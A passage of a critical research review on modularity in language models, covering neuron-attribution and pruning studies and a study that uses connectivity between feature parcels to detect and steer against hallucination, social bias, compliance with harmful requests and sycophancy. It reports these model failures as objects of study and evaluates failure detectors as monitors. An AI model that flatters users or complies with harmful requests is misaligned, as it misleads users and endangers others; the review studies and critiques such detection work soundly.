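This second finding is weaker than it sounds. Two matrices have a strong edge if they are linked to the same skills, so the algorithm has already grouped matrices by their mix of skills before the test compares the groups' mixes. With so many questions, even small differences can also be statistically significant. Shuffling the skill tags among the datasets and repeating the procedure would show how distinct the mixes would be if the tags meant nothing.

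The pruning method also affects the pattern of weights removed. Block pruning separates attention matrices from MLP matrices, which produces two peaks in the share of weights removed, while channel pruning produces one. A community could therefore partly reflect the type of matrix in it, regardless of which skills the datasets need.

The matrix communities also have blurred edges. The participation coefficient measures how widely a node's links are spread:

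$$P_i = 1-\sum_{s}\left(\frac{k_{is}}{k_i}\right)^2$$

where k_is is the weight of node i's links to community s and k_i is its total. A node with all its links inside one community scores 0, and one whose links divide evenly among four communities scores 0.75. Most matrices scored above 0.6. But if every matrix has an edge to every other, as it does before the thinning, scores like these are to be expected even if the communities differ in a subtler way.

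### Fine-tuning one community at a time

If a community of matrices handles particular skills, training only those matrices might be a good way to improve the skills. For each community, Bhandari and colleagues picked the datasets whose skill mix matched it best, then fine-tuned only that community's matrices on them. They compared this with fine-tuning a random set of matrices of the same size, fine-tuning all the matrices, and no fine-tuning.

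Fine-tuning the whole model gave the highest accuracy for all three models. Fine-tuning only a community did no better than fine-tuning a random set, although the community's weights changed more. Bhandari and colleagues take this to mean that models store knowledge in a distributed way, and recommend fine-tuning methods that use this distributed storage.

However, the random sets closely resembled the communities. If a community contained a query matrix, one of the attention matrices, the random set contained a query matrix from one or two layers away. Neighbouring layers may do similar work, so the comparison could miss specialization that extends over several layers. It could also miss a modest advantage, because the validation sets had 100 questions, which gives an accuracy near 50% a standard error of 5 percentage points. It is also unsurprising that training all the matrices works best,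 because it gives the optimizer far more weights to adjust.

Fine-tuning also addresses a slightly different question from the study's original one, because it shows where a model can learn to do better on a task, which may not be where the model does the task now. A model could have a specialized set of weights for arithmetic and still improve at arithmetic through changes elsewhere.

Bhandari and colleagues also compare language models to animal brains. They describe the octopus as having strongly separate neural circuits, the human brain as having specialized regions with a few links between them, and the brains of birds and small mammals as having specialized regions that depend heavily on each other. They place language models closest to birds and small mammals. But the study includes no animal recordings, so the comparison is an analogy for one null result and one set of overlapping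 communities.

### Finding neurons with minimal pairs

Han and colleagues replaced the tags with tasks of their own. Each item is a minimal pair, two prompts that differ only in a detail that changes the correct answer. The arithmetic prompt "132 - 129 =" becomes "130 - 129 =", and the answer changes from 3 to 1. In another pair, a person has just won a competition in one prompt and lost it in the other, so the expected feeling changes from joy to sadness. Because everything else stays the same, a neuron that responds differently to the two prompts must be responding to the changed detail or its consequences.

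Responding differently is not enough, because later layers may ignore the neuron. Jamaa and colleagues had found that localizers based only on activity did not reliably select the units a task depends on. Han and colleagues therefore used attribution patching, which also takes account of a neuron's effect on the output:

$$\text{attribution}_i = \bigl(z_i^{\text{original}}-z_i^{\text{alternative}}\bigr)\times\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}$$

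The first factor is the difference between the neuron's activations on the two prompts. The second is the gradient, which measures how much a small change in the activation would change the model's performance on the task. (Here L is a measure of success, not of error.)

Suppose the prompts are "The keys on the table" and "The key on the table", which need "are" and "is" as the next word. A neuron with an activation of 3 on the first prompt, 1 on the second, and a gradient of 0.2 scores (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4. A neuron scores 0 if its activation drops from 5 to 1 but has no influence on the next word, or if it strongly affects the next word but has the same activation on both prompts.

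The score estimates the effect of replacing the neuron's activation in one run with its activation in the other. Making this replacement separately for each of a million or more neurons would take far too long, but one gradient calculation gives estimates for all of them. The estimate assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in activation, which is often untrue in neural networks.

The team used six models from four families, with 24 to 123 billion parameters. The units were neurons in the middle of the MLPs, measured at the last token before the answer. There were 46 tasks in four domains:

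- Language had 8 tasks, mostly on agreement between words, such as choosing "this hat" or "these hats".
- Formal reasoning had 20 tasks, which covered arithmetic, logic, computer code and simple algorithms.
- Physical reasoning had 9 tasks, for example whether an object floats or a dropped glass breaks.
- Social reasoning had 9 tasks on emotions, beliefs, goals, relationships and norms.

A model's results counted for a task only if it got both versions right on at least 60% of the pairs, where guessing would give 25%. This left between 35 and all 46 tasks per model. For each task, the team added up each neuron's scores over all the pairs and kept the 0.1% of neurons with the highest positive totals, or between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons.

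### How much overlap is a lot

Han and colleagues measured the overlap between two tasks with the Jaccard index (intersection over union). The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. The difference was highly significant in each of the six models.

To judge these figures we need to know what two unrelated sets would share. If each set is a random share s of all the neurons, a share s² will be in both and 2s − s² will be in at least one, so the expected overlap is about

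$$J=\frac{s^2}{2s-s^2}=\frac{s}{2-s}$$

With s equal to 0.001, random sets would overlap by 0.05%. Tasks in different domains overlap about 60 times as much as that, and tasks in the same domain over 250 times as much. With 1,311 neurons per task, random sets would share one or two neurons, while tasks in different domains share about 76 and tasks in the same domain share about 300.

These counts can be read as evidence for or against modularity. Tasks in the same domain share far more neurons than tasks in different domains, as modularity requires. But even tasks in the same domain share less than a quarter of their neurons, and many neurons serve tasks in more than one domain.

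The chance level is too low if all tasks favour the same parts of the model. For example, if the most important neurons always lie in the same tenth of the layers, each set is a random 1% of those layers' neurons. The expected overlap then rises to 0.5%, and the 3.0% overlap between different domains is only six times chance. For chance alone to produce 3.0%, the neurons would have to come from about 1.7% of the model, or roughly one layer. The concentration of important neurons in the same layers probably explains part of the overlap between domains, and neurons whose activity varies widely on any input may explain more. A fairer comparison would use random sets with as many neurons in each layer as the real sets have.

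The result also depends on how many neurons the researcher keeps. The next table shows the overlap at four cut-offs and the chance level from the formula above.

| Neurons kept per task | Same domain | Different domains | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% |

Tasks in the same domain overlap more than tasks in different domains at every cut-off, so the finding does not depend on the choice of 0.1%. But the ratio falls from 5.4 to 1.4 as the sets grow. Han and colleagues expected some decline, because large sets overlap anyway, and they conclude that the specialized neurons are the ones with the highest scores. That seems right, and it means the four domains look most distinct among the highest-scoring neurons and gradually merge as lower-scoring ones are included.

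The team also tested whether an algorithm would recover the domains from the overlaps alone. It linked each task to the five it overlapped with most, applied hierarchical clustering, and cut the result into four groups. These matched the four domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78. This is strong agreement, but the algorithm was set to return four groups, so it might not show if, for instance, arithmetic and computer code naturally formed two groups of their own.

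### Borrowed neurons and damaged answers

Two tasks could share high-scoring neurons without the model's answers depending on them, so Han and colleagues ran ablations across tasks. They took the neurons that scored highest on one task, ran the model on another, and replaced those neurons' activations with the ones from the alternative prompt. If the two tasks depend on the same neurons, this should push the model towards the wrong answer.

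Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different ones. The domains differed a good deal:

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Drop from own domain's neurons | Drop from other domains' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.4 |
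| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 3.7 |

Language is the most clearly separate domain. Replacing other domains' neurons had almost no effect on it, and replacing its own neurons lowered accuracy in the other domains by only half a point. This is a double dissociation, and it fits the human evidence that Mahowald and colleagues describe. The result for social reasoning is much weaker, since the drops in accuracy went in the expected direction but were not statistically significant.

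The average makes the overall result look stronger than it is, because formal reasoning has 20 tasks and supplies about two thirds of the same-domain pairs. If each domain counted equally, the same-domain drop would be 19.1 points. Many of the formal tasks are also closely related. Nine are arithmetic, including symbolic and spelled-out versions of the same sums, which would probably share neurons even if the model had no general system for formal reasoning.

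The size of the drops also depends partly on the method. Replacing a neuron's activation with the one from the alternative prompt both removes information and supplies information that points to the wrong answer. In Qwen2.5-32B, this lowered accuracy within domains by 18.3 points, with each domain weighted equally. Setting the same neurons to zero lowered it by only about 5 points, and setting them to their average lowered it by 4.5. Both milder methods still lowered accuracy several times more within domains than across them. The neurons evidently carry the detail that decides the answer, but the model can usually answer correctly without them.

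Han and colleagues also give an example of free writing, in which they asked Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car would differ from one kept at room temperature. After they zeroed the top 5% of language neurons, the model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes. When they zeroed the top 5% of physical reasoning neurons instead, it wrote well-formed sentences but drew the wrong conclusions. This is only one example, and the two skills may not always separate so clearly. In the accuracy tests on the same model, replacing that many neurons from one domain lowered accuracy on tasks in the others by almost 17 points.

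### Whether the prompts or the pipeline could explain it

Tasks in the same domain tend to use similar words, so neurons that respond to vocabulary could produce the same groups. To check this, Han and colleagues clustered the tasks by the similarity of their prompts, without using the models' neurons. The best of four similarity measures used SBERT, a network trained to judge whether sentences have similar meanings, and matched the domains with an adjusted Rand index of 0.39. A simple comparison of which words the prompts contain reached 0.12.

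The team then fitted a regression to all 1,035 pairs of tasks to test whether belonging to the same domain still predicted overlap after accounting for similar prompts. It did with all four measures of prompt similarity, but the effect was much smaller with SBERT (0.14 standard deviations) than with the other three (0.38 to 0.47). Similar prompts therefore explain part of the pattern, and a better measure of similarity might explain more.

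None of these measures compares the tasks' answers. Most of the arithmetic tasks and several of the code tasks end in a number. A neuron that only promotes numbers in general would score zero, because it would be equally active on both halves of a minimal pair. But a neuron that helps the model choose between particular digits would score highly on addition, division and number sequences. Seven of the nine physical tasks also share a template with two solved examples. A useful test would be to give tasks from different domains the same form of answer and see whether their overlap rises.

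Another check used GPT-2 (124 million parameters). It got both versions of the language items right 77% of the time but scored below 10% in the other three domains, mostly because it gave the same answer to both versions. Tasks in the same domain still overlapped 2.7 times as much as tasks in different domains. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6, which was borderline significant.

Han and colleagues conclude that the modules depend on a model's ability to do the tasks, and that the datasets and method alone would not produce them. The evidence favors this conclusion, but they overstate the gap when they call the effect in GPT-2 an order of magnitude weaker. By their own measure, the difference between averages divided by the spread, GPT-2 scores 0.37 and the large models score at least 0.68. GPT-2 also differs from the large models in size and training, not only in skill. Testing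 one large model at several points in its training would show more directly whether the overlap appears when the skill does.

### Why the two studies disagree

The two results can both be true, because the studies group different things. A weight matrix in one of the 7-billion-parameter models has tens of millions of weights, while the top 0.1% of neurons would be about 11 per layer. If arithmetic and grammar used different neurons in every layer, both skills would still use every MLP matrix, and a method that gives each matrix a single number could not distinguish them.

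| | Bhandari and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | weight matrix | MLP neuron |
| Models | three related ones, about 7 billion parameters | six from four families, 24 to 123 billion |
| Evidence of a skill | GPT-3.5's tags for whole datasets | minimal pairs the model can solve |
| Importance of a unit | share of weights left after pruning | activation difference times gradient |
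| Number of groups | chosen by the algorithm | set to four |
| Adjusted Rand index | −0.05 to 0.08 | 0.78 |

The tasks differ as much as the units. A question in the first study can have several tags, and the method links every skill in a dataset to all the matrices that the dataset needs. Minimal pairs cancel out whatever the two prompts have in common, including most of the processing needed to read them, whereas the pruning method keeps all the weights that a dataset needs. Since every dataset consists of written questions, many of those weights will be the same each time.

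The size of the models may matter too. The first study did not require the models to be good at a dataset before counting it, and models of that size may have been weak in some of the areas tested. Based on the GPT-2 results, we would expect less separation in such models.

The two adjusted Rand indices are also not on a common scale. One compares groupings of 53 skills and the other compares groupings of 46 tasks, and the two sets of categories share only language and social cognition. Neither index compares groupings of a model's units. The 0.78 shows that tasks fall into four groups according to the neurons they use, but it does not show that the neurons themselves fall into four modules, and a neuron can rank highly on tasks in several domains.

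Hanna and colleagues show how much the answer can depend on the measure, even with the same tasks and models. They looked for circuits, small parts of a model's computation that are enough to reproduce its behaviour on a task. Each circuit was a set of connections among attention heads and MLPs. They studied five models on ten tasks, five formal and five functional in Mahowald and colleagues' sense.

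The team found no separate language module when it measured overlap between circuits. Circuits for formal tasks shared few connections with circuits for functional tasks, but they also shared few with each other. The team then tested whether one task's circuit could do another task while everything outside the circuit received activations from a misleading prompt. In this test, the circuits did divide by type. Circuits for formal tasks did better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and circuits for functional tasks did the reverse. Two circuits can evidently do similar work through mostly different connections.

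Han and colleagues took two of their eight language tasks from this study but found clearer overlap among the eight. One reason may be that neurons are a finer unit than connections between whole components. Another may be the choice of tasks, since five of the eight test some form of agreement between words, and three of those are versions of the same determiner and noun problem. The difference is also partly one of emphasis, because a 9.9% overlap between language tasks is small for a single language module but still much larger than the 1.0% they share with everything else.

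Running both methods on one model would settle why the two studies disagree. We could add up the attribution scores of all the neurons in each MLP and cluster the tasks again. If the adjusted Rand index fell sharply, the choice of unit would explain the disagreement. If it stayed high, the tags and the pruning would be the more likely causes. For now, the second study is better evidence, because its tasks isolate what they are meant to test and its ablations confirm that the neurons matter. The first mainly shows that whole weight matrices are too coarse a unit for finding skills like these.

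### Is modularity general to intelligent systems?

Han and colleagues conclude that if brains and language models develop the same modules despite their very different origins, modularity may be a basic property of intelligent systems. A detective story can require logic, an understanding of motives and some physics all at once, and they argue that a system using the same neurons for all of these would confuse them. Training would also suffer, because improving one skill would disturb the others. They suggest that the pressure to avoid these problems may be enough on its own to produce modules.

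The finding recurs in all six models tested, but the models are not independent cases. All are transformers trained on large amounts of human writing and then tuned to follow instructions, so the pattern could come from what they have in common. The models are also not fully independent of the human brain. People write about mathematics, feelings and falling objects in different words and different places, and a system that learns from their texts might pick up those divisions even if there is no general need for modules.

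The comparison with the brain is also less direct than it appears. Han and colleagues acknowledge that many of the tasks have never been given to people in a scanner, and that they assigned tasks to domains based on what is generally known about each brain network. For example, they assigned their four logic tasks to the multiple-demand network, although Kean et al. found that deductive reasoning draws on other regions. If Kean et al. are right, shared neurons for logic and arithmetic would be a difference from the human brain.

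Experiments with small networks suggest that the pressure to avoid interference is not always enough to make parts of a network specialize. Béna and Goodman built networks that had to process two digits at the same time, yet the halves of these networks specialized only when very few connections ran between them. A system can therefore handle two things at once without assigning them to separate parts. This does not refute the idea that interference encourages specialization, because recognizing two digits may cause less interference than combining logic with physics.

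Studies also use the word "modularity" for different findings. *The Connectome of a Large Language Model* reports that two small versions of Gemma 3, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters, have modular communities and other properties of brain networks. Its graphs link sparse features within a layer if they tend to be active on the same tokens. A community of such features might correspond to legal language or recipes as easily as to a cognitive skill. The communities are therefore evidence that graphs of models and brains have a similar structure, which is a weaker claim than that both separate language from reasoning.

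To test the general claim, researchers would need systems that do not learn from human text, such as agents trained only in simulated physical worlds, and tasks that interfere with each other to different degrees. If interference causes specialization, more interference should produce more specialization even when the amount of training stays the same. For large language models, the evidence already supports the narrower conclusion that the neurons most important for grammar are largely separate from those most important for arithmetic, code and logic.

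## Connections between parcels as signatures of model failures

A language model can use the same parcels for two answers but combine them differently, so the links between parcels might reveal failures that can't be seen in the activity of single parcels. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, looked for such links, mainly in Gemma2-2B, a model with about 2 billion parameters. They had grouped SAE features that respond similarly into 270 parcels, and another language model had named each parcel from the texts that activate it most. They compared normal answers with four kinds of failure: hallucination (false statements presented as fact), social bias, compliance with harmful requests, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear).

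### Two kinds of edge

The autoencoders in this study reconstruct the residual stream at each layer. The residual stream is the list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. Each feature has an encoder direction, which the autoencoder uses to detect the feature, and a decoder direction, which it uses to reconstruct the stream. If the decoder direction of a feature in an early layer points the same way as the encoder direction of one in a later layer, activity in the early feature should tend to raise activity in the later one.

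The structural edge from parcel p to parcel q is the average of this similarity over pairs of features:

$$S_{p\to q}=\frac{1}{|E_{pq}|}\sum_{(f,g)\in E_{pq}}\cos(d_f,\,e_g)$$

E_pq contains every pair (f, g) with f in parcel p, g in parcel q, and f in an earlier layer than g. The decoder direction of f is d_f and the encoder direction of g is e_g. The cosine between d_f and e_g is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they are opposite. The edge from p to q can differ from the edge from q to p.

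This formula uses only the autoencoders' weights, so it omits the model's attention heads and MLPs. If a name in the question affects a word in the answer, attention must have moved the information, and no structural edge records that. The average can also hide strong links. Four pairs with cosines of 0.8, −0.8, 0 and 0 give an edge of 0, the same as four unrelated pairs. Because the residual stream carries information forward, the same feature often reappears in the next layer, so a high cosine may only mean that both autoencoders found the same feature.

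Sun and colleagues kept the strongest 10% of structural edges and counted each parcel's neighbours. Parcels linked to perception and attention had 63 neighbours on average, while parcels linked to social and practical situations had 35. Llama-3.1-8B gave similar averages (67 and 32). This may be because the more connected parcels support many higher-level abilities. Parcel size could also contribute to the difference, because an edge averaged over few pairs of features tends to be further from zero by chance and is more likely to be in the top 10%. Comparing parcels of equal size would test this.

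The functional edge comes from running the model. For each answer, the team recorded the activity of every parcel at every token of the answer and correlated each pair of parcels across those tokens. They then applied the Fisher transformation to each correlation r:

$$z=\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}$$

This stretches the scale near 1 and −1. A correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.55, 0.9 becomes 1.47, and 0.99 becomes 2.65. The difference that marks a failure is

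$$\Delta w=\bar{z}_{\text{normal}}-\bar{z}_{\text{failed}}$$

where the bars stand for averages over answers. A positive Δw means that the edge is stronger in normal answers, and a negative one that it is stronger in failed answers.

The functional edge covers only the answer's tokens, so it leaves out the question. It also compares two parcels at the same token, so it misses cases where one parcel affects another at a later token. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that correlation does not establish influence, and they use the structural edges to guide their interpretation. This helps only a little, because a third parcel can still drive two parcels that have a structural edge between them.

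### What changes when an answer fails

For hallucination, the team used TruthfulQA, which has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and NQ-Open, which has 3,610 direct factual questions. For harmful requests, they used the 520 prompts in AdvBench. The table shows some of the edges they report. The last column gives the number of parcel pairs expected to reach a P value that low by chance if no edge really differed.

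| Dataset | Edge | Δw | P | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Veracity-Check Module – Affirmation Detector | 0.57 | 0.0087 | 316 |
| TruthfulQA | Geographic Retrieval – Country Identification | −0.68 | 0.026 | 944 |
| NQ-Open | Internal Geopolitical-Trivia Retrieval – Real-Name and Role Retrieval | 0.47 | 0.0017 | 62 |
| NQ-Open | Geographic Knowledge Retrieval – Fact-Retrieval Core | 0.44 | 0.0051 | 185 |
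| NQ-Open | Internal Geopolitical-Trivia Retrieval – Wikipedia Fact Retrieval | −0.74 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.07 |
| AdvBench | Negative-Motivation Detector – Negation and Self-Reference | 1.21 | below 10⁻³⁰⁰ | about 0 |
| AdvBench | Idea and Plan Detection – Procedural Guidance | −0.36 | 4.5 × 10⁻³⁸ | about 0 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that the two datasets produce different kinds of hallucination. On TruthfulQA, the model retrieves facts but does not check them well enough, so it repeats misconceptions. On NQ-Open, the parcels that retrieve facts are active but poorly coordinated.

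The results for the Country Identification parcel show how much this account depends on interpretation. The parcel was more active in hallucinated answers on TruthfulQA (a difference of 39.28, P = 0.0052) but more active in truthful answers on NQ-Open (39.66, P = 0.00002). The team's account can explain both results, since retrieving a fact helps with a direct question and can hurt when the question suggests a false association. But the parcel may just respond to countries. If TruthfulQA's misconceptions often involve countries, and NQ-Open's questions about countries are easier than the rest, the same pattern would appear without any difference in how the model checks its answers. The two results also may not concern the same parcel, because at least two of the 270 parcels have this name. One handles national origin in general, and the other responds especially to questions about China and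 its neighbours.

The strongest NQ-Open edge in the table also conflicts with its description. Sun and colleagues say that the link between trivia retrieval and Wikipedia retrieval is weaker in hallucinated answers, and treat this as evidence of poor coordination. But its Δw is −0.74, which by their convention means the link is stronger in hallucinated answers. The description could still be right if the two parcels had a strong negative correlation in truthful answers and a weaker one in hallucinated answers. Checking this would require the average for each group, since Δw gives only the difference between them. If the convention holds, this edge, the most significant of these NQ-Open edges, is evidence against the idea that hallucination comes from poorly coordinated retrieval.

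Parcels for negative motives and negation were more closely linked when Gemma2-2B refused a harmful request, while parcels for plans and procedures were more closely linked when it complied. The team describes this as a shift from control to carrying out instructions. These links may instead reflect the content of the answers. A refusal contains negations and refers to the model itself, and a compliant answer often contains a list of steps, so parcels that respond to such text would differ whatever process led to the answer.

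Sun and colleagues studied social bias with BBQ, a set of questions about short scenes where the fair answer is often that there is not enough information. On the 778 questions about disability, links between a parcel for comparing demographic groups and several that retrieve facts were stronger for biased answers. Four of the five links they highlight for biased answers involve the comparison parcel. A change in its activity would alter all four at once, so they are not separate pieces of evidence.

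The differences for sycophancy were much smaller. When users asked for feedback on a text or a solution, independent answers had a slightly stronger link between moral evaluation and making decisions (Δw = 0.28). Sycophantic answers had a stronger link between pride and detecting harassment (−0.26). The team describes some other negative differences as inhibitory links from one parcel to another, but a correlation has no direction, and a negative Δw does not mean either parcel suppresses the other.

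The four failures also fell roughly into two groups. Activity differences for hallucination and bias were larger in parcels related to knowledge and meaning, while those for refusal failure and sycophancy were larger in parcels related to controlling output. A language model sorted the parcels into these two categories using their descriptions, so the result is only as reliable as those descriptions.

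### How many differences chance would produce

The 270 parcels form 270 × 269 / 2 = 36,315 pairs. If no edge differed between normal and failed answers, about 1,816 would still have a P value below 0.05. Sun and colleagues name a correction for multiple comparisons in several other analyses, but none for the edges, so these P values appear uncorrected.

The Bonferroni correction would require a P value below 0.05 / 36,315, or about 0.0000014. Both AdvBench edges in the table pass easily. Neither TruthfulQA edge comes close, and the only NQ-Open edge that nearly passes is the one whose sign conflicts with its description. The correction is strict, so some of the other edges may be real. But with more than a thousand chance results to choose from, it is possible to find edges whose names suggest a plausible explanation for almost any failure.

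A direct check would be to shuffle the labels "truthful" and "hallucinated" among the answers, repeat all the tests, and count the edges with p-values below 0.05. If the real labels gave 5,000 such edges and shuffled labels gave about 1,800, connectivity would clearly differ between the two groups, although it would still be unknown which individual edges differed.

### Short answers and extreme correlations

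Each functional edge comes from the tokens of one answer, and there may be few of them. With T independent tokens, the standard error of a Fisher-transformed correlation is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{T-3}}$$

which is 0.33 for an answer of 12 tokens. Two unrelated parcels would therefore often get an edge of 0.3 or −0.3 by luck. Neighbouring tokens are also not independent, since a parcel that is active on one word is often active on the next. If each parcel's activity correlates at 0.5 from one token to the next, 12 tokens carry about as much information as 7 independent ones, and the error rises to about 0.49.

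Averaging over many answers removes most of this noise. If half of the 817 TruthfulQA answers were truthful and each edge had an error of 0.33, the standard error of Δw would be about 0.02, and a Δw of 0.57 would be very strong evidence of a difference. But the reported P value of 0.0087 implies a standard error of about 0.22, which requires the edge to vary between answers with a standard deviation of about 3. A Fisher value of 3 corresponds to a correlation of 0.995, so at least some of the correlations must be very close to 1 or −1. The same calculation for the three NQ-Open edges in the table gives standard deviations of 4.5 to 4.7.

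Very short answers would explain this. Over two tokens, any two parcels whose activity changes have a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, because a straight line fits any two points. Longer answers can also produce a perfect correlation if two parcels are active on the same single token and silent on all the others. The Fisher value of a perfect correlation is infinite, so the software has to replace it with a large finite number, and the average then depends on the number chosen.

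In the bias results, two edges have a Δw of −8.68. If two averages differ by that much, at least one must be 4.34 or more from zero, which corresponds to a correlation of at least 0.9997 in absolute value. BBQ's answer options are short, and fair answers often use one stock phrase while biased ones name a person or group. The largest edges may therefore reflect the length and wording of the answers and have little to do with how the model chose them.

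Longer answers can raise a similar problem. For 520 AdvBench answers to give a P value below 10⁻³⁰⁰ in an ordinary t-test, the refusals and compliant answers would have to differ by about seven standard deviations, leaving almost no overlap. Refusals tend to repeat a few standard phrases, which could make their edges nearly identical. To separate wording from mechanism, researchers could compare answers of the same length, leave out those with fewer than, say, 20 tokens, and measure the edges before the model writes its first word of refusal. That last measurement would have to use the question's tokens, which the current edges omit.

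### Detecting failures from the signatures

The team also used these differences to build detectors, each of which calculates 12 numbers per answer. Four are sums of the activity of the parcels and capabilities that differed most between normal and failed answers. (A capability is a weighted set of parcels linked to an ability such as verification.) Four measure how far the answer's edges differ from those of a typical normal answer. The last four measure whether the overall pattern is closer to the average normal answer or the average failed one. Logistic regression, a standard way of predicting a yes-or-no outcome, combines the 12 numbers into a probability of failure.

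Sun and colleagues divided each dataset into five parts, built the detector on four and tested it on the fifth, rotating the parts so that each was used once for testing. They chose the parcels and edges using only the four training parts, so an edge that differed there by luck would give no advantage in the test. The test results are therefore stronger evidence than the P values of individual edges.

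The table gives each detector's AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen failed answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1. The figures for hallucination, refusal failure and bias are averages over several datasets.

| Failure | Gemma2-2B | Gemma2-9B-IT |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.681 | 0.840 |
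| Refusal failure | 0.992 | 0.990 |
| Social bias | 1.000 | 0.992 |
| Sycophancy, factual answers | 0.685 | 0.617 |
| Sycophancy, feedback | 0.646 | 0.696 |

The hallucination detector did better on average than methods based on the model's uncertainty, the consistency of repeated answers, or the model's raw internal activity. This is useful because a false answer often looks just like a true one. The near-perfect scores for detecting refusal failure are less impressive, because the detector is given the finished answer, and a reader can usually tell from that whether the model has refused. The methods it was compared with used the likelihood of the text, the model's first few output probabilities, and the effect of small changes to the prompt. None of them classified the text of the answer, and a simple search for phrases such as "I cannot" might do nearly as well as the detector.

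The same applies to bias, where a detector that used the raw internal activity of Gemma2-2B scored 0.999. The labels are also a problem, because when three people classified 120 of the bias answers as normal or biased, their majority verdict matched the automatic label only 64% of the time. An AUROC of 1.000 therefore shows that the detector reproduces the automatic labels, which people often disagreed with. Agreement was 94% for both refusal and hallucination, but the hallucination figure excludes 47 of the 150 answers, many of which people had judged partly correct.

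These scores also do not show how much the edges contribute. Six of the 12 numbers use connectivity and six use only activity, so the team could measure the contribution by leaving out the first six. Other evidence suggests that connectivity contains useful information. *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) used the functional connectivity of models' neurons to predict how well the models generate language, and succeeded across model families and sizes. But connectivity can predict performance without adding information that activity doesn't already provide.

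Answer length could also help the detector. Measures of departure from normal edges grow with noise, and short answers have noisier edges. For 25 edges that are normal on average, noise alone would add about 3.3 to such a measure in an answer of 12 independent tokens and about 1.5 in an answer of 50. If hallucinated answers tend to be shorter or longer than truthful ones, the detector could use this difference to tell them apart without measuring coordination. It would be easy to compare the detector with one given only the answer's length.

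### Whether the detectors could monitor a model

Sun and colleagues describe their detector as a classifier of completed answers. It could help decide whether to show an answer to a user, but the tests do not show whether the signature appears early enough to stop the model partway through. Running the detector on the first 5, 10 and 20 tokens of each answer would show how soon it becomes reliable.

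The team also trained and tested a separate detector for each dataset. A monitor in real use would receive medical questions, requests for poems and harmful instructions in one stream, with no label showing which detector to use. A single detector may not transfer between datasets, since Country Identification is a sign of hallucination on TruthfulQA but of truth on NQ-Open. Training on one dataset and testing on the other would measure how well a detector transfers.

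The method also works on Llama-3.1-8B, a model from another family. Its detectors scored 0.691 and 0.663 on the two main hallucination datasets, and 0.984 and 0.953 on the two refusal datasets. But the team built them from Llama's own parcels and answers, so these results also leave open whether the same connections mark the same failures in both families.

Detectors can also raise many false alarms. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 0.84, its scores for truthful and hallucinated answers follow bell curves of equal width, and 100 of 1,000 answers are hallucinated. A threshold that catches 80 of the hallucinated answers would also flag about 257 of the 900 truthful ones, so only about one alarm in four would be correct. That could be good enough for choosing which answers to recheck, but it would be a poor basis for blocking them.

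### Changing the parcels to prevent failures

In a final test, the team steered the models by changing their internal activity as they generated text. They strengthened parcels that were more active in normal answers and weakened those that were more active in failed ones. They chose the strength of the changes using one set of examples and measured the results on another.

Steering made factual answers more accurate in both Gemma models. It also raised Gemma2-2B's refusal rate on AdvBench from 38% to 99%. Sycophancy changed by only about 2 percentage points in each test. In Gemma2-9B-IT, which already gave mostly fair answers, steering against bias slightly raised the share of fair answers on two sets of questions and lowered it on two others, including a drop from 88% to 85% on questions about disability.

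These results show that changing the chosen parcels can change the model's behaviour, which correlations could not establish. Steering random parcels equally strongly would show how much the choice of parcels matters. The refusal result also needs a test with harmless requests, because AdvBench contains only harmful ones and a model that refused everything would score 100%.

Steering changes how active certain parcels are, and any effect on the edges between them is a by-product, so it does not test the edges. To test one, researchers could shuffle a parcel's activity among the tokens of an answer, which leaves its average unchanged. If the edge between Veracity-Check Module and Affirmation Detector helps keep answers truthful, breaking it this way should produce more false answers than the same shuffle in a pair of parcels with no edge between them.

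## Matching groups of model units to human brain networks

So far, researchers have tested modules mostly within the model, by ablating them, steering them or reading the texts that activate them. Recordings of human brains can provide outside evidence. Suppose a person and a model take in the same story, and activity in a group of units labelled "memory retrieval" rises and falls with activity in a brain region that helps retrieve memories. The match supports the label, but only to the extent that we can rule out other reasons for the correlation.

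### How an encoding model works

An encoding model predicts the signal at one brain location from what the person is hearing or reading. In these studies, the predictors come from a language model's activity on the same words. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Record a volunteer's brain while stories play in the scanner, and run the transcripts through the language model.
2. Average the model's activity over the words spoken during each brain image, often about two seconds, and allow for the delay in blood flow, which peaks around five seconds after a word.
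3. Find a weight for each predictor so that the weighted sum matches the signal at the chosen location.
4. Use these weights to predict the signal during a story left out of step 3, and correlate the prediction with the recording.

Step 3 usually relies on ridge regression, which chooses the weights w that minimize

$$\sum_t\Bigl(y_t-\sum_j w_j x_{tj}\Bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_j w_j^2$$

where y_t is the brain signal in image t and x_tj is the value of predictor j at that time. The first part is the prediction error, and the second penalizes large weights. If two predictors are identical and each matches the signal perfectly, weights of 50 and −49 fit as well as 0.5 and 0.5. The penalty favours the second pair, which is much less likely to go wrong on new data. Researchers choose λ by testing several values within the training stories.

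Testing on a held-out story matters because a regression with enough predictors can fit almost any recording. Even a good encoding model's predictions usually correlate only modestly with the recorded responses, since fMRI is noisy and a brain does not respond identically to the same story twice.

### Response patterns in BERT and Llama

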